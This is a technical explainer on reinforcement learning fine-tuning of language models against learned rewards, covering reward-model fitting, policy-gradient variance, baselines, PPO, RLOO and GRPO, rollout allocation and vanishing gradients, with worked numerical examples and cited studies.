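# Variance of learned reward signals and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

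## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning adjusts a language model by sampling responses from it, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. It comes after pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches it to reply to a question instead of continuing it. Neither stage works well for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for which of two fluent, relevant replies is better, but people can often tell when they see both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those judgements into a number and trains the model to raise it.

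The method uses many samples. In an early application to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, generated two million responses, each only 24 tokens long, to teach GPT-2, a small model by current standards, to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. Several distinct problems increase the number of samples needed, and researchers call nearly all of them "variance" or "noise".

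### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score that stands in for human judgement. Third, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and use the scores to update the language model. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this procedure, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers in the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts in the second, and 31,000 prompts in the third.

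The human data consists of comparisons because people struggle to score text consistently on a fine-grained scale. Ziegler and colleagues found this in early experiments, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations, but choosing between two responses has since become the usual format.

Training needs a number, though, and a comparison only yields a winner. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired contests, supplies the link. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

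$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula therefore allows for disagreement between judges. On four-way comparisons for two of their tasks, the researchers who ran the GPT-2 experiments agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

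To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the collected comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. A reward model that puts the chosen response one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair. If it puts the chosen response one point behind, the loss is 1.31. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads its internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number.

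The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no predicted preference, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and a 4 on one prompt does not necessarily indicate a better response than a 2 on another. Scale also matters when comparing reward models, because doubling all the scores quadruples their variance without changing the order of any two responses. For this reason, developers often normalise the scores before training. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's responses.

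### From scores to an update

The language model under training goes by the name of *policy*: a probability distribution over responses, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A response sampled from it during training is a *rollout*. With light changes of notation, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective that training tries to maximise as

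$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The outer average is over prompts, and the inner one is over the policy's responses. The first term is the average score of those responses. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so a response that has become ten times as likely as at the start has a penalty of about $2.3\beta$.

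Training penalises movement away from the starting model because the reward model learned from comparisons between particular kinds of text, and its scores become less reliable on text unlike that. In the GPT-2 experiments, the penalty also kept continuations coherent and on topic, which mattered because labellers judged only style. According to Lambert, as of 2026 most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty, but many training runs for mathematical and other reasoning do not.

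The objective $J$ contains the learned score $r$, but developers want a high value of some true reward, which Razin and colleagues write as $r_G$ and treat as unknown. Developers train on $r$ in the hope that raising it also raises $r_G$.

Maximising $J$ means finding its gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. The average score is a sum over all possible responses of probability times score, far too many terms to compute. But only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and calculus gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this turns the gradient of the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses, which sampling can estimate. Leaving the penalty aside, $B$ rollouts for a prompt give

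$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} r(x,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Each rollout contributes an update direction that would make its response more likely, and its score sets the size and sign of the update. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, and the result is called the *advantage*. The update makes a rollout more likely if its score is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. In the simplest versions, every token in a response has the same advantage.

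The developer then takes a step of size $\alpha$, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta + \alpha \hat g$, and samples again from the changed policy. This sampling takes a lot of compute, and it has to be repeated because after a few updates the old rollouts no longer represent the current policy well. The GPT-2 sentiment runs made four passes over each batch of 1,024 rollouts and used nearly 2,000 fresh batches per run. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind those runs, and the later, related group relative policy optimization (GRPO) both follow this scheme. They use the same clipping rule to keep any single update from changing the policy too much, and differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage.

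### Reward variance, reward noise and gradient variance

*Reward variance* is the spread of scores across the responses that the policy gives to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side measures how far apart the scores of two randomly drawn responses tend to be. *Reward noise* is the difference between the score a response receives and the score it should receive, whether the error is random or systematic. *Gradient variance* is how much $\hat g$ changes from one batch of rollouts to the next. Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with reward variance, since reinforcement learning researchers usually use "variance" to mean gradient variance.

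A toy example shows how the three differ. It has one prompt, "Why is the sky blue?", and a policy that gives only four responses, each a quarter of the time. The policy has one adjustable parameter (a logit) per response, so the gradient variance can be calculated exactly. Here it is summed over the four parameters. Reward noise is given as the average squared error.

| Situation | Scores given | Correct scores | Reward variance | Reward noise | Gradient variance |
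|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear separation, 1,000 rollouts per update | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.00125 |
| Identical scores, any number of rollouts | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Near-ties, one rollout per update, no baseline | 10.1, 10, 10, 9.9 | 10.1, 10, 10, 9.9 | 0.005 | 0 | 75 |

With clear separation, the scores differ widely and are correct, and a thousand rollouts are enough to estimate the update accurately. This case has the highest reward variance in the table. With identical scores, the reward model has missed every difference between the responses, and the update is zero every time, which is stable but useless. In the near-tie case, the scores are also correct, but each update pushes up whichever response was sampled, even the worst one, with a weight of about 10. The typical error in the update is about 245 times the length of the true gradient.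 Subtracting the average score would cut the gradient variance from 75 to 0.0025.

So each quantity can be large while the other two are small or zero, but they are still related. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over images and text, takes the average reward as the baseline and expresses the gradient variance as the reward variance multiplied by a term that depends on the policy and not on the scores. This equation is not exact in general. It assumes that high- and low-scoring responses have gradient directions of similar size, and it omits the squared length of the true gradient, which should be subtracted. In the clear-separation example, the gradient variance for a single rollout is $2.5 \times 0.75 - 0.625 = 1.25$, and averaging over 1,000 rollouts divides that by 1,000. The direction of the relationship still holds. Widely spread scores give the policy something to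 learn from but also make individual rollouts push it more strongly in different directions, so one author can want more variance and another less without contradiction.

Reward variance is harder to separate from reward noise, because errors also spread scores out. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, splits the observed reward into a mean that depends on the response and a random remainder that averages to zero, so the measured reward variance includes variation from both. Suppose the four answers about the sky were equally good and a grader flipped a coin between +1 and −1 for each. The reward variance would average 0.75, which looks healthy even though it comes entirely from error.

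That split identifies only random error as noise. If a reward model always adds a point for length, that point is part of the mean, so the split counts it as signal. A learned reward model normally returns the same score for the same text, so for a fixed reward model the random error is zero and the split counts all of the error as signal. Lambert makes a similar distinction in his rule of thumb that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while preference data from AI judges is low-noise and high-bias. He uses "noise" for random error only, whereas reward noise in the wider sense defined above also includes bias.

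### Rollouts and labels are separate budgets

"Sample efficiency" can mean improvement per rollout or improvement per human judgement, and papers do not always specify which. Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 human comparisons for the sentiment task, or about one for every 400 of those two million rollouts. The reward model makes this possible because people judge only a few thousand examples, and the model then scores as many rollouts as the developer has the compute to generate.

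A large gain in label efficiency can come with a much smaller gain in rollout efficiency. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, in which a new method matched, with fewer than 20,000 labels, what the standard offline method achieved with 200,000. A larger reward model simulated the human choices. For each label, the new method samples sixteen responses to a prompt and submits for labelling the pair whose comparison looks most informative, while the offline method samples two. The new method therefore generates roughly 320,000 responses at the labelling stage, compared with 400,000 for the offline method, although it uses a tenth of the labels.

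Whether the label budget or the rollout budget matters more depends on prices. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, sometimes more than ten, while an AI-generated label costs less than a cent. At those prices, cutting the number of labels from 200,000 to 20,000 saves at least \$180,000 with human judges but less than \$1,800 with AI judges. A developer who relies on AI feedback may reasonably focus on the cost of computing rollouts rather than the cost of labels.

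### Overall quality or a single property

*General preference alignment* trains a policy on one score for overall quality. In the Gemma experiment, for example, the prompts cover writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics and more, and the measure of success is how often the simulated judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. The single score has to cover correctness, clarity, tone and anything else that affects the judge's preference, and nobody has specified how much each should count.

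*Targeted attribute control* trains a policy on a score for one property, such as positive sentiment or low toxicity. The score usually comes from an attribute classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text has the property. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, give a practical reason for using a classifier instead of a preference reward model. A preference reward model needs pairs of responses to the same opening text, which don't exist for most attributes, while a classifier can learn from separate labelled texts. Their toxicity classifier used a large set of labels that others had already collected, covering 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments.

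For a current example, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to rewrite toxic sentences as harmless ones. After supervised training on a filtered fifth of the available human-written rewrites, they ran GRPO on toxic sentences without reference answers. The reward was

$$R(s,o) = \lambda \cdot \mathrm{NonToxic}(o) + \mathrm{Sim}(s,o)$$

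where $s$ is the original sentence, $o$ the rewrite, $\mathrm{NonToxic}$ the classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless, $\mathrm{Sim}$ a measure of similarity in meaning, and $\lambda$ the weight on the classifier. The similarity term is there because "Have a nice day" would otherwise be an excellent rewrite of any insult.

The score measures a single attribute in one kind of task and overall quality in the other. An attribute score usually comes from a classifier, but the GPT-2 sentiment task used a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The same team used 60,000 comparisons, twelve times as many, for summarisation, where labellers had to judge overall quality.

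## Why one score per response gives a noisy update

Researchers call the estimate $\hat g$ from the previous section REINFORCE, after a 1992 algorithm by Ronald Williams. It equals the true gradient on average, but in any one batch it can be far off, even when every reward is correct.

Each rollout gives one estimate of the gradient, $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Averaging $N$ independent estimates leaves their mean unchanged and divides the variance by $N$. The standard error, the typical size of the average's error, is the square root of that variance, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

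Much of the variance can come from something that contributes nothing on average. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the update directions average out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If every reward rises by 10, each rollout's gradient estimate changes by 10 times its own update direction. These changes average to zero over all possible responses, but not over the few in a batch. Subtracting a baseline removes them, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout whose reward it is subtracted from.

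### A worked example with correct rewards

Take a policy that gives one of two responses to a prompt: a good one with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.9. The reward model scores them 11 and 10, and both scores are correct. The parameter of interest is the good response's logit. Its update direction is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ for a good rollout and $-0.1$ for a bad one, so the true gradient is

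$$0.1 \times 11 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 10 \times (-0.1) = 0.99 - 0.90 = 0.09$$

The last column below gives the number of rollouts at which the standard error is no larger than the gradient itself.

| Rewards | Baseline | Estimate from a good rollout | Estimate from a bad rollout | Variance | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | none | 9.9 | −1 | 10.69 | about 1,320 |
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.9 | 0 | 0.073 | 9 |
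| 11 and 10 | 10.1 (the mean) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.058 | about 7 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |

Without a baseline, nine rollouts in ten push the good response's probability down, and the tenth pushes it up 9.9 times as hard. These pushes nearly cancel, and the true gradient is the small average that remains. Even with 1,320 rollouts, the estimated gradient has the wrong sign about one time in six.

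Nearly all of this noise comes from the 10 points that both rewards share. With rewards of 1 and 0, nine rollouts would be enough. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model is arbitrary, so a developer could face either case on the same task. Subtracting the mean reward of 10.1 fixes the problem because bad rollouts then have slightly negative rewards, so every rollout moves the logit in the right direction.

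The best baseline is a weighted average of the rewards rather than their plain mean, with each reward weighted by the squared length of its update direction. Here it is 10.9, which removes the variance entirely, but that depends on having only two responses and one parameter. In practice, developers aim for the mean, which *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard near-optimal choice.

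Subtracting the mean helps little when the good response is rare. If the good response had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the number of rollouts needed would rise from 7 to 97. Even at 0.1, a batch of seven rollouts has a 48% chance of containing no good response.

### One number for hundreds of tokens

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the log-probability of the response is a sum over its $T$ tokens. With baseline $b$, the estimate from one rollout is

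$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Every token has the same advantage. If a sign error ruins a 300-token solution, the update pushes down on all 300 tokens, including the correct steps that came before the error. Those steps also occur in solutions that succeed, so over many rollouts the unwarranted pushes cancel. In a single batch they mostly don't.

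Suppose, to simplify, that one token out of 300 decides whether the response is right, half of the responses are right, and the advantage is +1 or −1. The other 299 tokens contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but if all the tokens' update directions vary equally, each of them adds as much variance as the decisive one. The total variance is then at least 300 times what it would be if the reward applied only to the decisive token, and it grows with the length of the response.

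### Where the baseline comes from

Nobody knows the policy's average reward on a prompt in advance, and it changes as the policy changes, so developers estimate it with a second network or extra rollouts.

PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, and trains it alongside the policy. The critic reads the prompt and the response so far, and predicts the final reward. Write $V_t$ for its prediction just before token $t$. Once the response is complete and has a score, the algorithm goes back over the tokens and works out an advantage for each. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how:

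- With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the actual reward minus the earlier prediction, $r - V_t$.
- With $\lambda = 0$, it is the change in the prediction when the token arrives, $V_{t+1} - V_t$, with the actual reward standing in for the prediction after the last token.

Values in between blend the two. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the critic so that its predictions come closer to the rewards the rollouts received.

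Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 just before the sign error and 0.1 just after it, and the final reward is 0. With $\lambda = 0$, the token with the error has an advantage of −0.7, and tokens that leave the prediction unchanged have an advantage of zero. This addresses the problem of one score for many tokens, but only if the critic is good, because its mistakes bias the gradient. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate uses the actual reward, which keeps it unbiased but increases its variance.

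The critic is typically about as large as the policy and has to process every rollout, which according to Choi and colleagues roughly doubles memory use and the compute needed for optimisation. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models in memory during PPO: the policy, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no critic. It samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each. If four responses score 11, 10, 10 and 10, their advantages are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. The gradient stays unbiased because no response affects its own baseline. But the baseline is a noisy estimate, so the variance of the advantage is $k/(k-1)$ times what it would be with the exact mean. The variance doubles with two responses but increases only 14% with eight. Larger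 groups take more generation time, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that stable training often requires a group of 16 or so.

GRPO also samples a group, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The same four scores give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Including a rollout's own reward in the mean multiplies the average gradient by $(k-1)/k$, which a larger step size can offset.

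The division does not make the update for a single prompt any more reliable, because it scales the signal and the noise equally (*SocialRL*, 2026). *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes the division as a learning rate that adapts to the variance, and proves that dividing RLOO's advantages by their standard deviation gives exactly GRPO's advantages.

Across prompts, however, dividing by the standard deviation changes what training optimises. If rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it multiplies the prompt's gradient by 2 at $p = 0.5$, by 3.3 at $p = 0.1$ and by 10 at $p = 0.01$. With large groups, this amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues,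 2026) credits Davis and Recht with proving that GRPO optimises an arcsine transformation of this kind.

Changing the weights can make predicted probabilities much less accurate when the outcome is a matter of chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the probability that disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. With GRPO, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.29 on average. The average difference was 0.04 or less with PPO, RLOO, or GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

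When an event has a 70% chance and a policy's predictions cluster around 70%, raising a prediction by a small amount $\varepsilon$ gains $\varepsilon/0.7$ if the event happens and loses $\varepsilon/0.3$ if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and loss are equal, so the policy should stay where it is. But the spread of rewards within a group scales with the same factors, $1/0.7$ and $1/0.3$, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels them. The policy is then pushed up 70% of the time and down 30% of the time by equal amounts, and its predictions drift towards certainty.

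### More prompts or more rollouts per prompt

A real batch contains many prompts, and each has its own true gradient. Suppose a developer can afford $N$ rollouts per update and takes $m$ from each of $N/m$ prompts. If the baselines are fixed in advance, Choi and colleagues show that the gradient variance is

$$\frac{1}{N} V_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{N} V_{\text{between}}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much single-rollout estimates scatter around the true gradient for their prompt, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the true gradients differ across prompts. The average of $m$ rollouts from one prompt has variance $V_{\text{within}}/m + V_{\text{between}}$, because extra rollouts reduce only the scatter within that prompt. Averaging over $N/m$ prompts reduces the variance to $(V_{\text{within}} + mV_{\text{between}})/N$. By this formula, one rollout per prompt always gives the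 lowest variance for a fixed total of $N$ rollouts.

The same team checked this on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. At each step they compared one rollout from each of many prompts with eight rollouts from each of an eighth as many prompts. Both versions used the same total number of rollouts and the same baseline for each prompt, a pass rate from earlier rollouts. The eight-rollout version had higher gradient variance at all 20 training steps. The gap was wider for prompts from several domains than for mathematics prompts alone, as one would expect if gradients differ more between kinds of task than within one.

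The experiment supports the direction of the formula but gives little information about the size of the effect. The team inferred the variance from running averages kept by the optimiser and reported the comparison as a graph. The ready-made baseline also removes the main reason for sampling a group of responses. Without such a baseline, an algorithm such as RLOO has to estimate one from the group, and the estimate is poor when the group is small.

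Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, include that cost. For the leave-one-out baseline, the variance becomes

$$\frac{m}{N} V_{\text{between}} + \frac{1}{N} V_{\text{within}} + \frac{1}{N(m-1)} V_{\text{baseline}}$$

The last term comes from estimating the baseline, and it shrinks as the group grows. The best group size is $1 + \sqrt{V_{\text{baseline}}/V_{\text{between}}}$. The team estimated these quantities partway through training on five tasks, using models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The last two columns below are calculated from their estimates. The final column shows how much the variance would rise with eight rollouts per prompt instead of one if the baseline were already exact.

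| Task | $V_{\text{baseline}}/V_{\text{between}}$ | Best group size | Cost of eight rollouts instead of one, exact baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number base conversion | 7 | 4 | +82% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | +24% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 | +15% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18 | +2% |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507 | 24 | +1% |

On the two standard mathematics datasets, almost all of the variance is within prompts, so spreading rollouts over more prompts helps very little. One rollout per prompt is still better in principle, but the choice matters mainly when different prompts produce very different gradients. The formula leaves out several parts of ordinary GRPO training, including the division by the standard deviation, and the measurements cover only gradients in the models' last four layers.

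Benchmark results suggest that group size is not critical within a broad range. Gong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with five fixed group sizes and compared average accuracy on ten mathematics benchmarks. Training with groups of 8, 16 or 64 gave averages between 43.7% and 44.5%, while groups of 4 and 32 gave about 41%. No theory of variance predicts a dip at 32 alone, so differences of a few points may be chance. Adjusting the group size during training gave the highest average, 45.1%. The measurements also show that the best group size changes during training, whereas an earlier paper by Zhou and colleagues, an overlapping team, had called it universal for a given dataset and model.

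In the multi-domain runs of Choi and colleagues, RLOO with two rollouts per prompt came within half a point of DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, with eight. RLOO scored 56.4 against DAPO's 56.8 on one model and 48.3 against 48.0 on the other. Their own method beat both, with 58.1 and 49.9. It also uses two rollouts per prompt, but it predicts the baseline for each from the policy's internal activations on the other, using linear regression. This provides something close to a critic's baseline with almost no extra computation.

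### How many bits a reward carries

Besides variance, another explanation for the large number of rollouts is that each one provides little information. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) makes this argument in a study of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains small added matrices instead. Every token of the example answer provides information in supervised training, whereas in policy-gradient training all the information about the task comes through the advantage, which carries a few bits per rollout, however long the rollout is. If a rollout has thousands of tokens, that is roughly a thousand times less information per token than in supervised training.

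The team's evidence concerns how small the added matrices can be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the model could absorb at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA has 3 million adjustable numbers, which should be more than enough, and it did match full fine-tuning. The result is consistent with the argument, but a model that already has a lot of mathematical knowledge might also need only a small change. The result does not show how many rollouts that change requires.

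A right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit per response on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it conveys 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08, because failure is nearly certain. A learned reward model can convey more because it can distinguish more than two levels of quality, but it still gives only one number per response.

The limit is clearest when the model has no idea of the answer. Suppose it has to learn an arbitrary number between 1 and 1,000. One supervised example is enough, but if the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", even a perfect learner needs about 500 guesses on average. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested a memorisation task of this kind in 60 small training runs and found the predicted gap.

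Fine-tuning rarely starts with a model that knows so little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post that its author labels speculative, notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It proposes that so few bits are enough because all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting the next token is irrelevant to it. According to the post, the limit still applies when the model has a lot to learn. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and it needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time.

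This seems right, but counting bits cannot account for the noise in the gradient. In the worked example, adding a baseline cuts the number of rollouts needed from 1,320 to 7, even though each rollout still provides 0.47 bits. The bit count sets an upper limit on how much a developer can teach the model with a given number of rollouts, but a poor estimator can fall far short of that limit.

### Does a strong starting model make the noise harmless?

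In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that gradient variance was not much of a practical concern in RLHF, because the warnings about it came from models with random or weak starting parameters. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which does reduce variance. Summed over a token's logits, the variance of the update direction is $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is the probability of token $i$. This is almost 1 if the model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, and about 0.02 if it gives one token 99%.

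One experiment tested the idea by varying $\lambda$ in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained for helpful and harmless dialogue. The reward rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 1, the setting with the most variance and the least bias. With $\lambda = 1$ and PPO's clipping removed, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the reference answers 52% of the time, compared with 32% for standard PPO. On a summarisation task with a different model, the gap was much smaller, at 70% against 68%.

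These results made a good case for dropping the critic, and RLOO and GRPO have since become common. But the results show only that the harm from the critic's bias outweighed the benefit of its variance reduction. Reducing variance without adding bias still seemed to help. On the summarisation task, RLOO with four rollouts per prompt won 78% of comparisons, against 71% for single rollouts with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. Some of that gain may come from the extra rollouts.

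Concentrated probability reduces the signal as well as the noise. When the good response in the worked example becomes ten times rarer, the variance with a mean baseline falls by a factor of six, but the gradient falls by a factor of nine, and the number of rollouts needed rises from 7 to 97. A strong starting model therefore helps most when it already gives good responses fairly often. The dialogue models in the 2024 experiments also wrote very short answers, averaging between 16 and 104 tokens depending on the training method. The Olmo 3 measurement allowed responses of more than 32,000 tokens, and an update from one reward spread over that many tokens can be much noisier.

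## Reward models that barely separate the policy's responses

More rollouts make the estimated gradient more accurate, but they do not make the true gradient larger. If the policy's likely responses to a prompt all score about the same, the true gradient for that prompt is close to zero, and even a perfect estimate barely changes the policy. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* and found many such prompts in standard text-generation tasks. In 2025, Razin and a different team applied the result to learned reward models and showed that a policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every response correctly.

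### Why the gradient vanishes

If a policy gives a good response with probability $p$ and a bad one otherwise, and the good response scores $\Delta$ higher, the reward variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The gradient of the average score with respect to the good response's logit is $p(1-p)\Delta$. Both are small when the two scores nearly tie or the good response is rare.

When two responses get nearly equal rewards, the gradient is small however the policy is built. The gradient is also small when the good response is rare, but this is because the policy uses softmax to turn logits into probabilities. When a response's probability is near 0 or 1, changing its logit barely changes the probability. Raising the logit by one takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.27%. If training could adjust the good response's probability $p$ directly, the gradient would equal the reward gap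 $\Delta$ no matter how rare that response was.

Supervised training also uses softmax, but it doesn't have this problem because it maximises the log-probability of an example answer, so the gradient for that answer's logit is $1-p$. At $p = 0.001$ this is 0.999, while the reinforcement learning gradient is about $0.001\Delta$.

For rewards between −1 and 1, Razin and colleagues (2023) prove a general bound:

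$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\bar r(x)\big\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,s(x)^{2/3}$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on prompt $x$, $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $L$ is the response length in tokens. $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the logits are to changes in the parameters.

A tighter bound than the published one follows from a short argument. Subtracting the average reward leaves the gradient unchanged, so each response contributes its update direction multiplied by how far its reward is from the average. That distance is at most $s(x)$ on average. Softmax limits the length of the update direction to $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma$ per token, or $\sqrt{2}\,L\gamma$ for the whole response. The length of the gradient is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\gamma\,s(x)$.

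Neither version contains the average reward. The policy learns as little from a prompt on which every response scores −0.9 as from one on which every response scores 0.9, although only the first leaves much room for improvement.

### Why the optimiser does not repair it

Adam, the usual optimiser, compensates for small gradients by dividing each parameter's update by a running average of its recent size, but it does this for the batch as a whole, not for each prompt. If one prompt contributes a gradient of length 1 and another a gradient of length 0.001, and both affect the same parameters, Adam rescales them together and the second prompt still has a thousandth of the influence. A higher learning rate has the same limitation. PPO doesn't help either, because at the start of each round of updates its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

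GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation separately for each prompt. If a reward model's scores for one prompt are a thousand times too close together, this division restores their normal spread, but it also magnifies any errors in the scores by the same factor. Rare good responses remain a problem. With a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight responses contain no success, so all eight rewards are the same and there are no differences to rescale.

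### How often it happens

Razin and colleagues (2023) looked for vanishing gradients in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks, using GPT-2 and the similarly small T5-base. They estimated the standard deviation of the reward for each prompt from ten responses. On three of the tasks, many prompts had a standard deviation near zero even though their average reward was low. The clearest cases were the tasks of answering questions about stories and describing a table in one sentence. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so almost all its responses were about equally bad.

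On these two tasks, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward had correlations of 0.48 and 0.46 with how much reinforcement learning changed the prompt's average reward. For supervised training, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

These correlations do not prove that small gradients were the cause, because when good responses are rare, the policy also seldom samples them, which makes the gradient estimates poor. To separate the two explanations, the team built classification tasks with few enough possible answers to calculate the gradient exactly. In one, a small language model rated the similarity of two sentences on a six-point scale. The team first trained the model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. They then rewarded a single label with +1 and all others with −1. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the model had learned to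 give.

Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. Noise in the gradient estimate therefore cannot fully explain the slow learning.

The team also tried some common fixes on the story questions. The default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates reached at most 0.053, more random sampling 0.077, and a bonus for varied output 0.080. Supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the result to 0.537, because it makes the desired kind of response common enough for the policy's rewards to differ. A shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples, still led to 96% of the reward reached with the full phase.

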